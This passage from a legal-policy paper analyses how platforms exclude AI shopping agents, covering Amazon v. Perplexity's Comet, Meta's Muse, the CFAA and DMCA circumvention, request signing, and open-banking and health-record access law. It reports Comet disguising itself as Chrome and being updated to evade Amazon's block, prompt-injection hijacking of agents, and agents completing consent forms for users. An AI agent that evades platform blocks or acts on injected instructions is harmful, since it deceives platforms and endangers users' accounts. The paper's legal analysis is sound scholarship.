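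Meta has not publicly answered the block and did not respond to three news organizations that asked. Its position can only be inferred from its refusal to remove Amazon and from what it said at launch. Meta presented Muse as a product under the user's control, saying that people choose what it connects to, approve each purchase, see a record of everything it has done, and can disconnect a service at any time. That description does not address whether Amazon also has a say.

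Meta says Muse cannot see passwords, but Meta itself may be able to. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* cites a WIRED report that Meta acknowledges it could technically access the machine that holds them, although company policy forbids its staff to look. Amazon's concern about credentials is therefore reasonable until Meta releases the encrypted version it has promised.

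Before Amazon's request, Muse could have complied with the Agent Terms by identifying itself. Afterward, no technical change would have been enough, and anyone who sent Muse to the store was in breach. Those users then learned this from the on-screen notice, so they can't argue that they didn't know. Amazon put them in breach without having to show who accessed its computers or that it lost $5,000. There is no public sign that Amazon has sued Meta, and it may not need to while the block works. Maruccia reports that Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

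### Whether platforms should be able to exclude agents

Amazon's first argument for excluding agents is security. Kaba cited reports that attackers could hijack Comet through prompt injection, and complained that Perplexity claimed broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. A shop that cannot tell agents from customers also has trouble investigating an attack or warning those affected. These are good reasons to require agents to identify themselves and to exclude any with a known security flaw, but they do not justify excluding every agent, including those with a better security record than the average customer's laptop.

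The argument from cost is weaker, because Amazon could have avoided much of its spending by letting Comet in instead of detecting and blocking it. But detection was expensive because Comet was disguised, which Amazon didn't choose, and an agent that identified itself would have cost Amazon less to manage.

Amazon's remaining concern is its relationship with customers. Kaba argued that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method, and that it did not let customers add an item to an existing delivery. Customers are surely better judges of whether that matters. Amazon's interest in advertising is more serious, though the letter did not mention it. Semafor's *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (2026) predicts that retailers like Amazon will resist agents because they want human attention to sell to advertisers, and contrasts Amazon with Shopify, which welcomed Muse.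 If advertising helps pay for the store, shoppers who send agents contribute less to running it, but so do shoppers who ignore the ads, and no one thinks they are breaching any terms.

Perplexity argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall*. This doesn't settle the contract question in Perplexity's favor, because users' permission came with conditions and they can't pass on more than they have. It works better as an argument about what those conditions should be. A user who shops through an agent is entitled to buy the product, pays the same price and receives the same parcel, so a platform should have a reason for objecting to how the order was placed.

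Amazon's own conduct makes its reasons look less neutral. In April 2025 it introduced "Buy for Me", which lets customers in the Amazon app have an AI agent buy products from other shops' websites. Morton reports that small businesses, including some brands that do not sell on Amazon at all, complained that Amazon displayed their products without consent. Amazon also has shopping assistants, and SiliconANGLE (2025) points out that one of them, "Help Me Decide", differs from Perplexity's agent mainly in that it keeps customers looking at Amazon's website. Scot Wingo, a consultant quoted by Modern Retail (2025), thinks Amazon wants to be "the front door" and not "the back end of the internet".

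Amazon could reply that any shop is free to ban "Buy for Me" in its own terms, as eBay in effect has. If Amazon removes shops that object, it does for them what it asked Meta to do. According to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*, Amazon also began supporting feeds in March 2026 through which merchants can choose to send their products to its related program, Shop Direct. Inconsistency doesn't make a contract unenforceable, but it does weaken the claim that custom requires agents to have the other business's consent. A small shop can't object until it discovers that Amazon is selling its goods, while Amazon has engineers watching for agents.

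Hendrickson's comparisons also support her argument less than she suggests. Delivery apps so often listed restaurants without permission that California passed a law in 2020 requiring an agreement first. Ryanair spent years in court trying to stop travel agents from selling its tickets. Both industries show that businesses want a say over intermediaries, but neither had settled the matter voluntarily. Meta is also poorly placed to complain, because it sued Bright Data over automated collection from Facebook.

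Contract law is a better place for this dispute than the CFAA. A platform that wins recovers its losses, nobody risks prison, and customers can, at least in principle, read the terms. These advantages make it easy to defend a term requiring agents to identify themselves. Contracts now in use generally let the platform exclude any agent for any reason, which is harder to defend when the platform has a competing agent.

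### Limits from consumer and competition law

No federal consumer statute specifically prohibits a shop from banning AI agents. Congress could pass one, as it did for another kind of contract term in the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids clauses that stop customers from posting honest reviews. Under general contract law, a court can refuse to enforce a term that is unconscionable, meaning roughly that the stronger party imposed it unfairly and that its content is unreasonably one-sided. Customers cannot negotiate Amazon's terms, which helps to show unfair imposition, but it is hard to show that a ban on agents is unreasonably one-sided when customers can still buy the same product without an agent.

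A customer who can't shop by hand because of a disability has a much better argument. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires businesses open to the public to make reasonable changes to their policies, and in Robles v. Domino's Pizza (2019) the Ninth Circuit applied the act to a restaurant chain's website and app. Courts disagree about whether the act covers a business with no physical premises. Amazon would take a legal risk by enforcing its broad definition of an agent against such a customer.

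Arbitration clauses and class action bans may keep many challenges out of court. The eBay update that named AI agents also tightened the company's arbitration rules. According to Morton, users can no longer join a class action as members or bring claims on the public's behalf, and only new users may opt out of arbitration. American Airlines also bars class actions. A customer who loses an account over one agent purchase would have to pursue the claim alone, for a small sum, although government agencies could still act.

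Competition law generally leaves companies free to choose whom they deal with, and in Verizon v. Trinko (2004) the Supreme Court was reluctant to make even a monopolist help its rivals. A clause barring agents is a little different, because it restricts which products the platform's customers may use. An agent provider could argue that Amazon makes shoppers give up competing assistants to have an account. The provider would have to prove that Amazon has power in a properly defined market and that the clause shuts rivals out of a substantial part of it. That is harder to prove because Shopify welcomes Muse, so agents can shop elsewhere.

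hiQ tried a more promising approach in its dispute with LinkedIn. It turned the interference claim around and accused LinkedIn of disrupting hiQ's contracts with its own customers by cutting off the data they had paid for. The Ninth Circuit thought this raised serious questions, and suggested that a company which bans only its potential competitors from public data may be competing unfairly under California law. The provider of an agent could say the same of a platform that blocks outside agents while promoting its own. Its claim would be strongest for product pages that anyone can open. For the pages behind the login, a platform with well-documented security reasons would have a good answer.

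## Blocking agents, and agents that do not identify themselves

A platform that bans AI agents in its terms can also try to block them with software. If the block works, the platform doesn't need to sue. If an agent's provider gets it past the block, the platform will call that unauthorized access, even though the user's password was still valid.

### Amazon's barrier and Comet's disguise

When a browser requests a page, it sends the site a user-agent string, a line of text that gives the browser's name and version. Nothing verifies the string, so a browser's maker can set it to anything. Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome. Amazon said it could have blocked the Assistant if the string had identified the Assistant, and SCC Online describes Perplexity's decision not to send such a string as central to the dispute.

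According to the complaint, as quoted by PPC Land, Perplexity refused to identify Comet's agent, so Amazon's engineers had to study network traffic and browser data to tell it from ordinary customers. On August 19, 2025, Amazon put up a barrier to keep the agent out of private customer accounts, but it says a Comet update evaded the barrier within a day. Amazon puts its damages at "well in excess of $260,000". It also says that agents posing as people complicate its billing, because advertisers pay for human views and Amazon has to filter out the rest.

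Perplexity's supporters reply that browsers commonly don't identify themselves. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) notes that browsers, privacy tools and testing frameworks omit identifying strings "every single day". Eric Rescorla, who used to work at Mozilla, explains in Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* that sites often disable features for browsers they don't recognize, so browser makers imitate the popular ones. Chrome's own string also mentions Mozilla and Safari. Vivaldi and Brave, which, like Comet, share Chrome's underlying code, send Chrome's string much of the time.

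This is a good explanation of why Comet used Chrome's string at first, but a poorer one of why Perplexity kept using it after Amazon asked for something else, and it doesn't explain the August update. Amazon also alleges that other browsers with agents use a distinct string for the agent's requests. If so, a browser can be compatible with websites without hiding its agent.

### Whether a block on the tool is a gate

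The test in Van Buren is whether the gates to a computer are up or down, but the Supreme Court did not decide whether only code can be a gate. Amazon's barrier is code, so it might seem to count as a gate either way.

A platform would argue that a password check and a block on Comet are both programs that refuse a request. The block protected logged-in accounts, so hiQ's rule about public pages doesn't help Perplexity. Kaba also relied on the statement in Power Ventures that once a platform has revoked permission, "technological gamesmanship" will not excuse liability. Craigslist v. 3Taps (2013) treated a letter and a block on the visitor's IP addresses as withdrawing permission even for a public site, although hiQ has since undermined that decision.

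The opposing argument is that a block on the tool is only a term of use written in code. Amazon's barrier detects which program someone is using but does not verify their identity as a password check would. A user it blocks can open Safari on the same laptop and see the same orders, addresses and saved cards. McSherry and colleagues argue that only someone who gets around an authentication gate, such as a password check, enters "without authorization".

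The second argument is stronger for local agents. If the user is the person who accesses the account, as the Ninth Circuit held, then that person is allowed in, and the barrier only restricts the method of access. Oracle v. Rimini Street supports this argument, because downloading by a method Oracle had forbidden was not a computer crime.

The argument works less well for a cloud agent. If a court decides that the provider enters the account, a block on the provider's computers shuts out a legal person as well as a program. Power Ventures protects a provider that gets around an unexplained IP address block, but a notice like the one Amazon showed Muse's users makes the reason clear.

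### Password managers, ad blockers and screen readers

Some sites stop people from pasting into the password box, and some password managers fill it in anyway. The password manager bypasses a restriction in the site's code, but the right person still logs in with the right password. A rule that treats every restriction in code as a gate could make this a federal offense.

Ad blockers are closer to what Amazon alleges. When a site detects the blocker and withholds the page, the blocker's maker releases an update that the site doesn't detect. Rescorla asks what would happen if a site's terms banned ad blockers and the site sued Brave, a browser with a built-in ad blocker, for not declaring it in the user-agent string. The site would have a case under Amazon's reasoning. He adds that the publisher Axel Springer has already sued the ad-blocking company Eyeo, though under copyright law.

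One way to separate gates from other blocks is to ask whether the platform would accept the same login from different software. If it would, it has refused the program rather than the user. This test is better than asking whether the user can reach the same page with an ordinary browser. The browser test gives sensible answers for password managers and ad blockers, but not for screen readers, which read pages aloud and operate buttons for blind users. A block aimed at automation can stop a screen reader by accident, and the user may be unable to use an ordinary browser without it.

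Agents differ from these tools because they make choices, and an attacker can hijack them through prompt injection. A shop therefore has a better reason to block an agent than to block an ad blocker. But the shop's reason doesn't matter under the gates test, so a rule broad enough to cover Comet's update would also cover the ad blocker's update.

A shop can build a gate in the stricter sense by requiring, for example, a fingerprint or a one-time code before payment. If the user supplies it, the agent has the user's permission for that step. An agent that got past the check without the user would have permission from neither the user nor the shop.

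### Whether concealment changes the answer

Concealment matters less to authorization than the word "disguise" suggests. Comet's user-agent string misidentified the software but not the account holder, and a false browser name doesn't end the user's authorization to use the account. The Ninth Circuit knew that Perplexity had declined to identify the Assistant and still found that the user was the one who accessed Amazon.

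Concealment can still help prove knowledge. Power's executives lost partly because their emails showed that they understood Facebook's objection, and an update released a day after a block could be similar evidence. If a Perplexity executive did tell Amazon that Comet was not "agentic", that would be harder to defend than Comet's user-agent string, because browser makers have no custom that would excuse a false answer to a direct question.

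Amazon also relied on concealment for a claim that the appeal did not address. Its original complaint, as Educated Guesswork reproduces it, included a claim under the CFAA's fraud provision, section 1030(a)(4), which prosecutors used against Nosal. Amazon alleged that Perplexity sent "concealed commands" that passed for requests from logged-in customers.

The fraud provision also requires access, so this claim faces the same obstacle as the one the panel rejected. Even without that obstacle, Amazon would have to show that it was defrauded in sales made at its own prices. In Kousisis v. United States (2025), the Supreme Court held that lying to obtain a deal can be federal wire fraud even without an intent to cause economic loss. Amazon could argue that it would have refused these orders had it known about the agent. But the requests came from its customers' sessions, and the customers wanted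 the goods, so the deception was narrower than Amazon's wording implies.

The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 prohibits circumventing the controls that event ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits. An agent that does so could put its provider or user in violation of the Act, whether or not its access was also unauthorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

### Copyright law's ban on circumvention

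Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gives platforms a claim that doesn't depend on the CFAA. It forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, and supplying a tool designed mainly for that purpose. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove $5,000 in loss, and a court can award $200 to $2,500 per violation. The ban on supplying tools is a particular risk for providers, because it applies even if only the user contacts the platform.

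In 2025, platforms used section 1201 to challenge automated collection. In October, Reddit sued Perplexity and three data suppliers, including SerpApi, which sells search results that its software collects. Reddit accused the suppliers of bypassing Google's defenses to take Reddit posts from search results, and Perplexity of using what they took. In December, Google sued SerpApi for allegedly bypassing the same defenses. Rescorla distinguishes these cases from Comet's because they involve companies that collect content for themselves, while Comet retrieves a page for the user who asked for it.

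A mere request to stay away does not seem to be enough. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed a section 1201 claim by the publisher Ziff Davis against OpenAI. The claim relied on robots.txt, a file that site owners use to tell bots which pages to avoid. The judge compared it to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. Amazon's rule that agents must identify themselves is also only a request, unlike its August barrier.

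Two older cases come closer to an agent in a user's account:

- **Ticketmaster v. RMG (2007).** RMG's software got past a test meant to tell people from bots. The judge found that Ticketmaster would probably win under section 1201, although it had not shown the loss that the CFAA requires. This was one of the theories behind the victory that Goldman compares with Amazon's case.
- **MDY v. Blizzard (2010).** MDY sold Glider, a program that played the online game World of Warcraft for paying subscribers. Blizzard, the game's maker, used detection software called Warden to exclude such programs, and MDY altered Glider to avoid it. The Ninth Circuit held MDY liable for supplying the tool, although its customers had valid accounts.

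MDY v. Blizzard is the best precedent for a platform because Warden blocked the tool. But the court found MDY liable only with respect to the live game world, which players could reach only through Warden. MDY was not liable with respect to the game's code and individual images, because players already had those on their computers and Warden did not control access to them.

The same limit would weaken a shop's claim. Anyone can see a kettle's photograph and description in an ordinary browser, so a block on Comet hardly controls access to them. The user's past orders and delivery address are facts, which copyright does not protect. The shop could rely only on whatever is original in its personalized pages, which is not much. A social network or a newspaper with a subscriber login has more copyrighted material to protect, so an agent that reads articles there runs a greater risk than one that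 shops.

A provider would also argue that it designed its browser to run errands, not to circumvent. That may not be enough, because the statute also covers a component of a product, and the platform would point to the update as one. The provider would do better in a court that follows Chamberlain v. Skylink (2004), in which another appeals court required a connection between the circumvention and copyright infringement, because a shopper who reads a product page does not infringe copyright. The Ninth Circuit rejected that requirement in MDY, so section 1201 is most useful to platforms in the western states, where the CFAA claim against a local agent is now weakest.

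### How an agent can sign its requests

Cryptographic signatures would replace the user-agent string with an identity that other software cannot easily copy. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a general method for signing web requests in 2024. A working group there took up a version for bots and agents, Web Bot Auth, in 2025. It works as follows:

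1. The provider creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address under its own name.
2. The agent's software attaches a signature made with the private key to each request. The signature covers the address of the site and an expiry time, which limits anyone's ability to copy and reuse it.
3. The platform looks up the public key and checks the signature against it. A match shows that someone with the provider's private key signed the request.
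4. The platform admits the agent, limits what it can do, or refuses it.

Engineers at Google and at Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, wrote early drafts of the method for signing agents' requests. OpenAI has signed its ChatGPT agent's requests since 2025. Amazon's cloud business supports the method for customers who build agents, and payment networks have adapted it for purchases.

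Signing requests suits cloud agents best, because the private key can stay on the provider's computers. If a provider put the key in a browser on millions of laptops, someone would extract it and use it to sign their own requests. The provider could instead sign each request on its own server and send the signature to the user's device. The platform could also require proof that the device is running approved software, but Rescorla objects to such checks because they let sites stop people from using software of their choice.

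### What identification would settle

Signatures would settle disputes about whose software made a request. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its bots to get around websites' restrictions. Perplexity (2025) replied that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to it three to six million unrelated requests a day from BrowserBase, a cloud browser service, when Perplexity made fewer than 45,000. If requests had been signed, Cloudflare could have checked which ones were Perplexity's.

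A shop could also block one unsafe agent without having to guess about the others, and tell a provider which of the provider's sessions looked like account compromises.

But a signature identifies the provider, not the user, and doesn't show what the user asked for. An agent hijacked by a prompt injection would sign the attacker's requests just as it signs the user's.

Identification does not decide whether the platform may refuse the agent. It does make refusal easier, so a provider that expects a block has little reason to identify its agent. Rescorla similarly says in a footnote that separate identities for agents work less well where the site isn't cooperating. Providers would have more reason to identify their agents if the law limited a platform's power to exclude agents that identify themselves.

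Signing could weaken a provider's legal position. When a platform refuses a signed agent, the provider knows exactly whom the platform is excluding, so the refusal resembles Facebook's letter to Power more than an unexplained block on an IP address. If the provider's server signs all of a local agent's requests, a platform could also cite that as evidence of control, which the Ninth Circuit left undefined. A court should be slow to accept that argument, because it would favor providers whose agents do not identify themselves.

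## Bank accounts and health records: laws that let a customer send in a third party

No statute obliges a shop to deal with the software its customers choose, so a shop can refuse even an agent that signs its requests. American and European laws make it harder for banks and for companies that keep medical records to turn away a third party the customer has sent, although the American banking rule is on hold. Where such a law applies, the platform needs a legally accepted reason to refuse.

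### Passwords given to budgeting apps

Bank customers were sending software into their accounts long before AI agents existed, usually to show all their balances and spending in one budgeting app. The usual method worked like this:

1. The customer typed their bank username and password into the app.
2. The app passed them to a data aggregator, a company such as Plaid that connects apps to thousands of banks.
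3. The aggregator's computers logged in to the bank as the customer, often every day.
4. Software copied the balances and transactions from the account pages.

The industry calls this screen scraping. It differs from the scraping in hiQ because it happens behind a login and with the account holder's consent. A cloud agent that holds the user's password does much the same thing, except that it can also act on what it finds.

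Banks took part in the practice early. Citibank ran its own aggregation portal by 2000, and the following year the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance for banks that offered such services. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, estimates in *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024) that at least 100 million Americans had authorized a third party to enter their accounts by 2022, and that third parties entered or tried to enter accounts at least 50 billion times that year. Britain, where customers have a legal right to do this, reached 10 million users in July 2024, about half the American figure as a share of population.

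Screen scraping is dangerous because the customer's password opens everything in the account, including transfers, and the bank can't easily tell the aggregator's login from a thief's. The customer's only sure way to end the access is to change the password. The Consumer Bankers Association's *CBA Comment on CFPB SBREFA Outline for Rulemaking* (2024) calls screen scraping "fundamentally unsafe" and adds that many customers wrongly think deleting an app ends its access. Banks have a commercial interest in this argument because the apps compete with them, but the CFPB also named shared passwords and excessive data collection as inherent risks. In 2022 Plaid settled a class action for $58 million over claims that it had used login screens resembling the banks' own and had collected more data than the apps needed.

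Banks responded with blocks, contract terms and eventually an alternative to sharing passwords. Several large banks interrupted aggregators' access in late 2015. In January 2017 JPMorgan Chase agreed to give Intuit, which then owned the budgeting app Mint, access through tokens instead of passwords. Later that year the CFPB advised, in non-binding principles, that banks' terms should not deter customers from granting access to others and that access should not require customers to hand over their credentials. U.S. Bank's current terms are consistent with that advice.

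Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open banking regulation in 2026* (2026), from the law firm Ballard Spahr, reports that banks are moving to token access but that scraping with passwords is still common. The Kansas City Fed's *Open Banking* says technical barriers and a lack of common standards are holding back wider use.

### What the 2024 rule gives a customer

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, requires financial companies to give consumers, on request, the information they hold about their accounts. This duty is "subject to rules" from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which did not finish them until October 2024. The final rule, *Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024), covers checking and similar accounts, credit cards, and payment services such as digital wallets. It exempts the smallest banks, and its original deadlines for the others ran from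 April 2026 to April 2030.

The rule does not cover a shop's ordinary customer accounts. Amazon Pay, which people use at other companies' shops, might count as a digital wallet. A card saved for purchases from Amazon itself would probably not bring the store under the rule, because the CFPB excluded products that only help a seller collect its own payments.

The rule gives access to information and does not let anyone operate the account. For an agent that has to pay an electricity bill, the difference matters:

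| What the agent needs | What the bank must supply under the 2024 rule |
|---|---|
| Whether there is enough money | The current balance, including transactions not yet settled |
| What the last bills came to | At least 24 months of transactions |
| The amount and date of the next bill | Only if the customer has scheduled the payment through the bank |
| An account to pay from | The account and routing numbers, or a substitute number |
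| Making the payment | Nothing, so the agent must go through the electricity company or a payment service |

Before a third party can ask for any of this, it must give the customer a separate, clear disclosure that names the company, the bank, the categories of data and the expected duration. The third party must certify in the disclosure that it accepts the rule's limits, and the customer must sign it electronically or on paper. The bank checks the identities of the customer and the third party, and may ask the customer to confirm which accounts and data they mean to share.

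An AI agent could undermine the customer's signature, because an agent working in the user's browser can tick a box and type a name, and the bank would see only its customer's session. The rule requires the customer's "express informed consent", and a provider that let its own agent complete the form would have a weak claim to have obtained it. Providers would do well to stop the agent at that page, as several already do at login.

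The limits on the third party are strict by software industry standards. It may collect, use and keep data only as reasonably necessary for the service the customer requested. Targeted advertising, selling the data and promoting other products do not count as part of any service. Permission lasts at most a year unless the customer renews it, and it must be as easy to withdraw as to give. The third party may use the data to improve the requested service, but training a general-purpose AI model on people's bank transactions would be hard to fit within that exception.

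A bank may refuse a third party because of a specific risk it knows about, but the refusal must relate directly to that risk, and the bank must treat similar companies alike. It can refuse a company that fails to show adequate security or to publish basic details such as its legal name and contact address. A bank could plausibly cite an agent's known weakness to prompt injection, but it would have trouble doing so if it admitted another provider's agent with the same weakness or promoted one of its own. Amazon, by contrast, can refuse a customer's agent under its own terms without giving a reason.

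The CFPB's rule does not ban screen scraping outright, but it requires banks to build a separate interface for third parties and forbids banks from letting them into it with customers' passwords. A bank therefore can't comply just by tolerating scrapers. Once the interface works, the rule does little to stop the bank from blocking companies that log in with customers' passwords instead.

Local agents fit this scheme badly. If the user's own browser requests the page and the user is the one accessing the site, as the Ninth Circuit held about Comet, the bank is serving its customer. Nobody needs to sign a disclosure, so the customer loses the protections that come with one. The provider receives pictures of the account page without having promised to limit how it uses them. The rule would put the heaviest duties on providers that choose token access, and few or none on those that read the screen.

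### From Kentucky to the White House

Forcht Bank, a small bank in Kentucky, sued as soon as the CFPB finished the rule, along with the Kentucky Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks. After the change of administration, the CFPB stopped defending the rule, and in July 2025 it announced plans to reconsider it. The court paused the case. In August the agency published a notice with about 36 questions for the public on fees, security, privacy and who may request data.

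By then the court had moved the largest banks' deadline from April 1 to June 30, 2026, but they still had to prepare for it, so the banks went back to court. They asked it to suspend the deadline and bar enforcement until a year after the litigation ended, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). On October 29, Judge Danny Reeves granted a preliminary injunction. He thought the banks would probably show that the CFPB had exceeded its powers and acted arbitrarily. According to Orrick's *District court halts CFPB from enforcing Section 1033 rule* (2025), the order delays compliance only until the CFPB finishes its reconsideration, a shorter period than the banks had requested.

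An unrelated funding problem then slowed the rewrite. In a status report to the court that December, the CFPB (2025) said that the Justice Department had concluded the agency could not lawfully draw its usual funding from the Federal Reserve, and that the agency expected to have enough money to operate until at least the end of the month. It had planned to issue new rules immediately and take comments later. After it lost a court fight over the funding and received $145 million, it returned to the ordinary process of proposing a rule first, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Returns to Full Open-Banking Rewrite After Cash Infusion* (2026).

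By August 10, 2026, the CFPB had sent a proposal to the White House office that reviews regulations. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, this review ordinarily takes no more than 90 days and often much less. The 90 days ended in early November, but the CFPB does not appear to have published the proposal by early December, so its contents are known only through press reports about fees.

The 2024 rule is still in the Code of Federal Regulations. Consumer Finance Monitor points out that the injunction binds only the CFPB, so state attorneys general might try to enforce the rule. If the order also postponed the compliance dates, as Orrick's account suggests, states would not yet have a deadline to enforce. An appeal to the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, is also on hold.

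States may legislate instead. Two matching bills in New York, both in committee in June 2026, would give customers rights over every kind of consumer financial product and over small business accounts, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. In Congress, the GUARD Financial Data Act would depart from the 2024 rule by protecting password-based scraping. Aggregators would have to explain the risks of scraping and let customers opt out, and banks could not block access for customers who had not opted out. That law would be more useful to a cloud agent that logs in with a password, but it would preserve the method that banks and the CFPB both consider riskier.

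For now, a provider that wants token access to American bank accounts needs a contract with the bank or with an aggregator that has one.

### Must a "representative" be a fiduciary?

The CFPB's 2024 rule depends on Dodd-Frank's definition of "consumer", which covers a person and any "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for that person. The CFPB concluded that a company that had completed the authorization steps was a representative and could therefore request data as if it were the customer.

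The banks interpret "representative" by the words listed before it, "agent" and "trustee", because courts often give a general word at the end of a list a meaning similar to the words before it. Agents and trustees are fiduciaries, so the law requires them to put the other person's interests ahead of their own. On that view, "representative" covers someone such as a guardian or an executor, but not a budgeting app with a signed form. PYMNTS's *Court Halts CFPB's Open Banking Rule as Banks, FinTechs Await Rewrite* reports that Reeves agreed, at least provisionally, and read section 1033 as limited to the consumer or "a fiduciary-like agent".

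Financial technology companies prefer the ordinary meaning of "representative", which is anyone a person has chosen to act for them. The trade association FDATA asked the CFPB to affirm a "broad, plain-meaning definition". After the injunction, Penny Lee, president of the Financial Technology Association, similarly said that consumers have the right to share data with "the authorized representatives they choose", according to American Banker's *Court halts compliance with CFPB's final open banking rule*.

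The CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025) asked eight questions about the word "representative," including what would distinguish a representative from an agent if both had to be fiduciaries. That question is meant to test the banks' reading that a representative must be a fiduciary, since courts dislike interpretations that make a word redundant. The banks can answer that a court-appointed guardian is a fiduciary without being the person's agent or trustee, so "representative" would still cover someone the other two terms do not.

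The statute's instruction to promote standard data formats somewhat supports the technology companies' view of whom Congress had in mind. Congress would have had little reason to want standard formats if it expected requests only from account holders and a few guardians. But standard formats also help account holders move their own data from one program to another.

The text alone doesn't settle the matter, but the practical consequences favor the broader reading. 

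More than 100 million people already use third parties that owe them no fiduciary duty, and a narrow reading would leave them dependent on whatever terms their banks offered. The CFPB's definition also applies to the rest of its governing statute, so narrowing it could have effects well beyond data requests.

An agent's provider could qualify under the 2024 rule by completing the three steps and accepting the limits, but the AI software could not, because the rule is written for a company with a legal name that can make promises. Under the fiduciary reading, most providers would not qualify. Google's help page, for example, makes the user responsible for what Gemini does during a task, which is close to the opposite of what a fiduciary undertakes.

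A provider could choose to accept fiduciary duties. Investment advisers in the United States already owe them to clients, even when they serve those clients mainly through software. The duties would matter most where the agent gives advice. If an agent recommends a savings account and its provider earns a commission from the bank, a fiduciary would have to address that conflict of interest, whereas the 2024 rule controls only what the provider does with the data. A fiduciary requirement therefore makes some sense for agents that make financial choices, but it seems excessive for one that only checks whether the electricity bill has been paid.

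### Who pays for the connection

The CFPB's 2024 rule forbids banks from charging customers or third parties for access, although Section 1033 does not mention fees. The CFPB reasoned that fees "would obstruct the data access right that Congress contemplated", but in 2025 it asked whether that was correct.

PCBB (2026), which serves community banks, recounts that in July 2025 JPMorgan Chase told aggregators it would begin charging them for access to customer data, under a fee schedule that could have cost Plaid up to $300 million a year. The bank argued that only 13% of the 1.89 billion requests it received in one month came from something a customer had just done. By November it had paid agreements with four aggregators that account for more than 95% of the third-party requests on its systems.

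Banks argue that secure connections cost money to run and that companies that profit from them should contribute. Opponents answer that a bank could use fees to price competitors out of the market. The American Fintech Council's *Joint Trade Acting Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) Director Russell Vought* (2026), a letter signed by nine trade groups, including retailers, opposes both fees and any cap on free requests. The letter calls the fee ban statutory, but the ban is in the rule, not the statute. FDATA claims that no open banking system anywhere permits fees, but Britain leaves room for commercial charges on some services beyond the basic ones that the law requires. The letter's claim that nearly every G7 country has a no-fee approach to basic access is safer.

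The reported compromise would let banks charge after a certain number of free requests (PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*). That would affect agents more than most software. A customer who checks a balance twice a week makes about nine requests a month. An agent that checks every hour so it can pay a bill as soon as the money arrives makes about 720. Most of those would also be the kind JPMorgan complained about, because the customer is asleep or at work when the agent makes them. Banks could reduce the cost by notifying the agent when the balance changes, but a bank that earns a fee for each request has less reason to do so. Berry (2026), in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, reports that experts expect either the banks or the technology companies to sue, depending on how the CFPB designs the fees.

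### Europe: a license in place of the bank's consent

The European Union settled the argument over banks' consent with its second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which has applied since January 2018. It gives customers with online payment accounts the right to use outside services that gather data from their accounts (account information services) or place payment orders with the bank at their request (payment initiation services). An American data request can't be used to place a payment order.

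The bank must give these companies access without requiring a contract. In exchange, each company needs authorization or registration from a national regulator and insurance against the losses it may cause. It must identify itself to the bank whenever it connects, and may not use the data for other purposes. A bank can refuse access only for objective, documented reasons relating to fraud or unauthorized entry, and must report the refusal to its regulator.

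Competition law had already moved in this direction in 2016, when Germany's competition authority decided that German banks' standard terms unlawfully restricted competition by telling customers not to enter their PINs and one-time codes on other companies' payment sites. The banks had justified the terms as a security measure, but the authority said the terms shut out rivals and were not necessary for security. One could raise the same objection to terms that bar every AI agent.

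PSD2 still allows some screen scraping. Its technical standards, in force since September 2019, let a bank choose between providing a dedicated interface and letting licensed companies use the customer's login page, as long as they identify themselves there. In June 2023, the European Commission proposed replacing PSD2 with a third directive and a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The proposal would make the dedicated interface the normal route, list obstacles that banks may not create, and require a dashboard where customers can see and cancel permissions. Parliament and Council negotiators reached a provisional agreement in November 2025. PSD2 continues to govern access until the new rules apply.

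An agent whose provider has no license gets none of these rights. The bank may block it, and the provider may be breaking the law, since only authorized companies may offer payment services. Whether the provider is offering one depends on the product. A cloud agent that logs in to a bank and pays the electricity bill looks very much like a payment initiation service. The provider of a local agent would argue, as Perplexity did in California, that the customer is using a tool to place their own order. That argument may be weaker in Europe, because the definition covers services that initiate payments at the user's request, regardless of whose computer contacts the bank. The simplest solution for a provider is to work with a company that already has a license.

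The European approach has an advantage over the American dispute about two permissions. A regulator decides which companies are fit to access accounts, so the decision doesn't depend on a bank's commercial interests or a customer's careless click. The drawback is that a small provider has to get a license, or pay someone who has one, before it can offer to read a customer's balance.

### Health records

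American health law reached a similar result by prohibiting refusals to share records. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 forbids "information blocking", which means practices likely to interfere with access to, or the exchange or use of, electronic health information. It applies to health care providers, developers of certified record systems, and networks that exchange records. Developers and networks face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A practice is lawful if another law requires it or if it fits one of the exceptions written by the Department of Health and Human Services.

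The security exception resembles the CFPB's test for refusing a third party. The practice has to address a specific security risk, so a general objection to bots isn't enough. The company also has to apply the practice consistently and without discrimination.

Under this law, developers of certified systems must offer a standard interface through which patients can connect an app of their choice, normally with a token. Health regulations also avoid the dispute in banking over the word "representative". A "personal representative" is someone with legal authority to make health decisions for the patient, such as a parent. The fee rules list personal representatives separately from "another person or entity designated by the individual", and the exception that allows fees does not cover electronic access by either. Congress could end much of the banking dispute by adding a similar phrase to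 section 1033.

### Real Time v. PointClickCare

The leading case on automated access to health records involves business customers, in this case nursing homes. PointClickCare runs the record system that many nursing homes use. Real Time Medical Systems analyzes those records for signs that a resident is getting worse, such as a developing infection. The nursing homes gave Real Time logins, and its software used them to download reports automatically.

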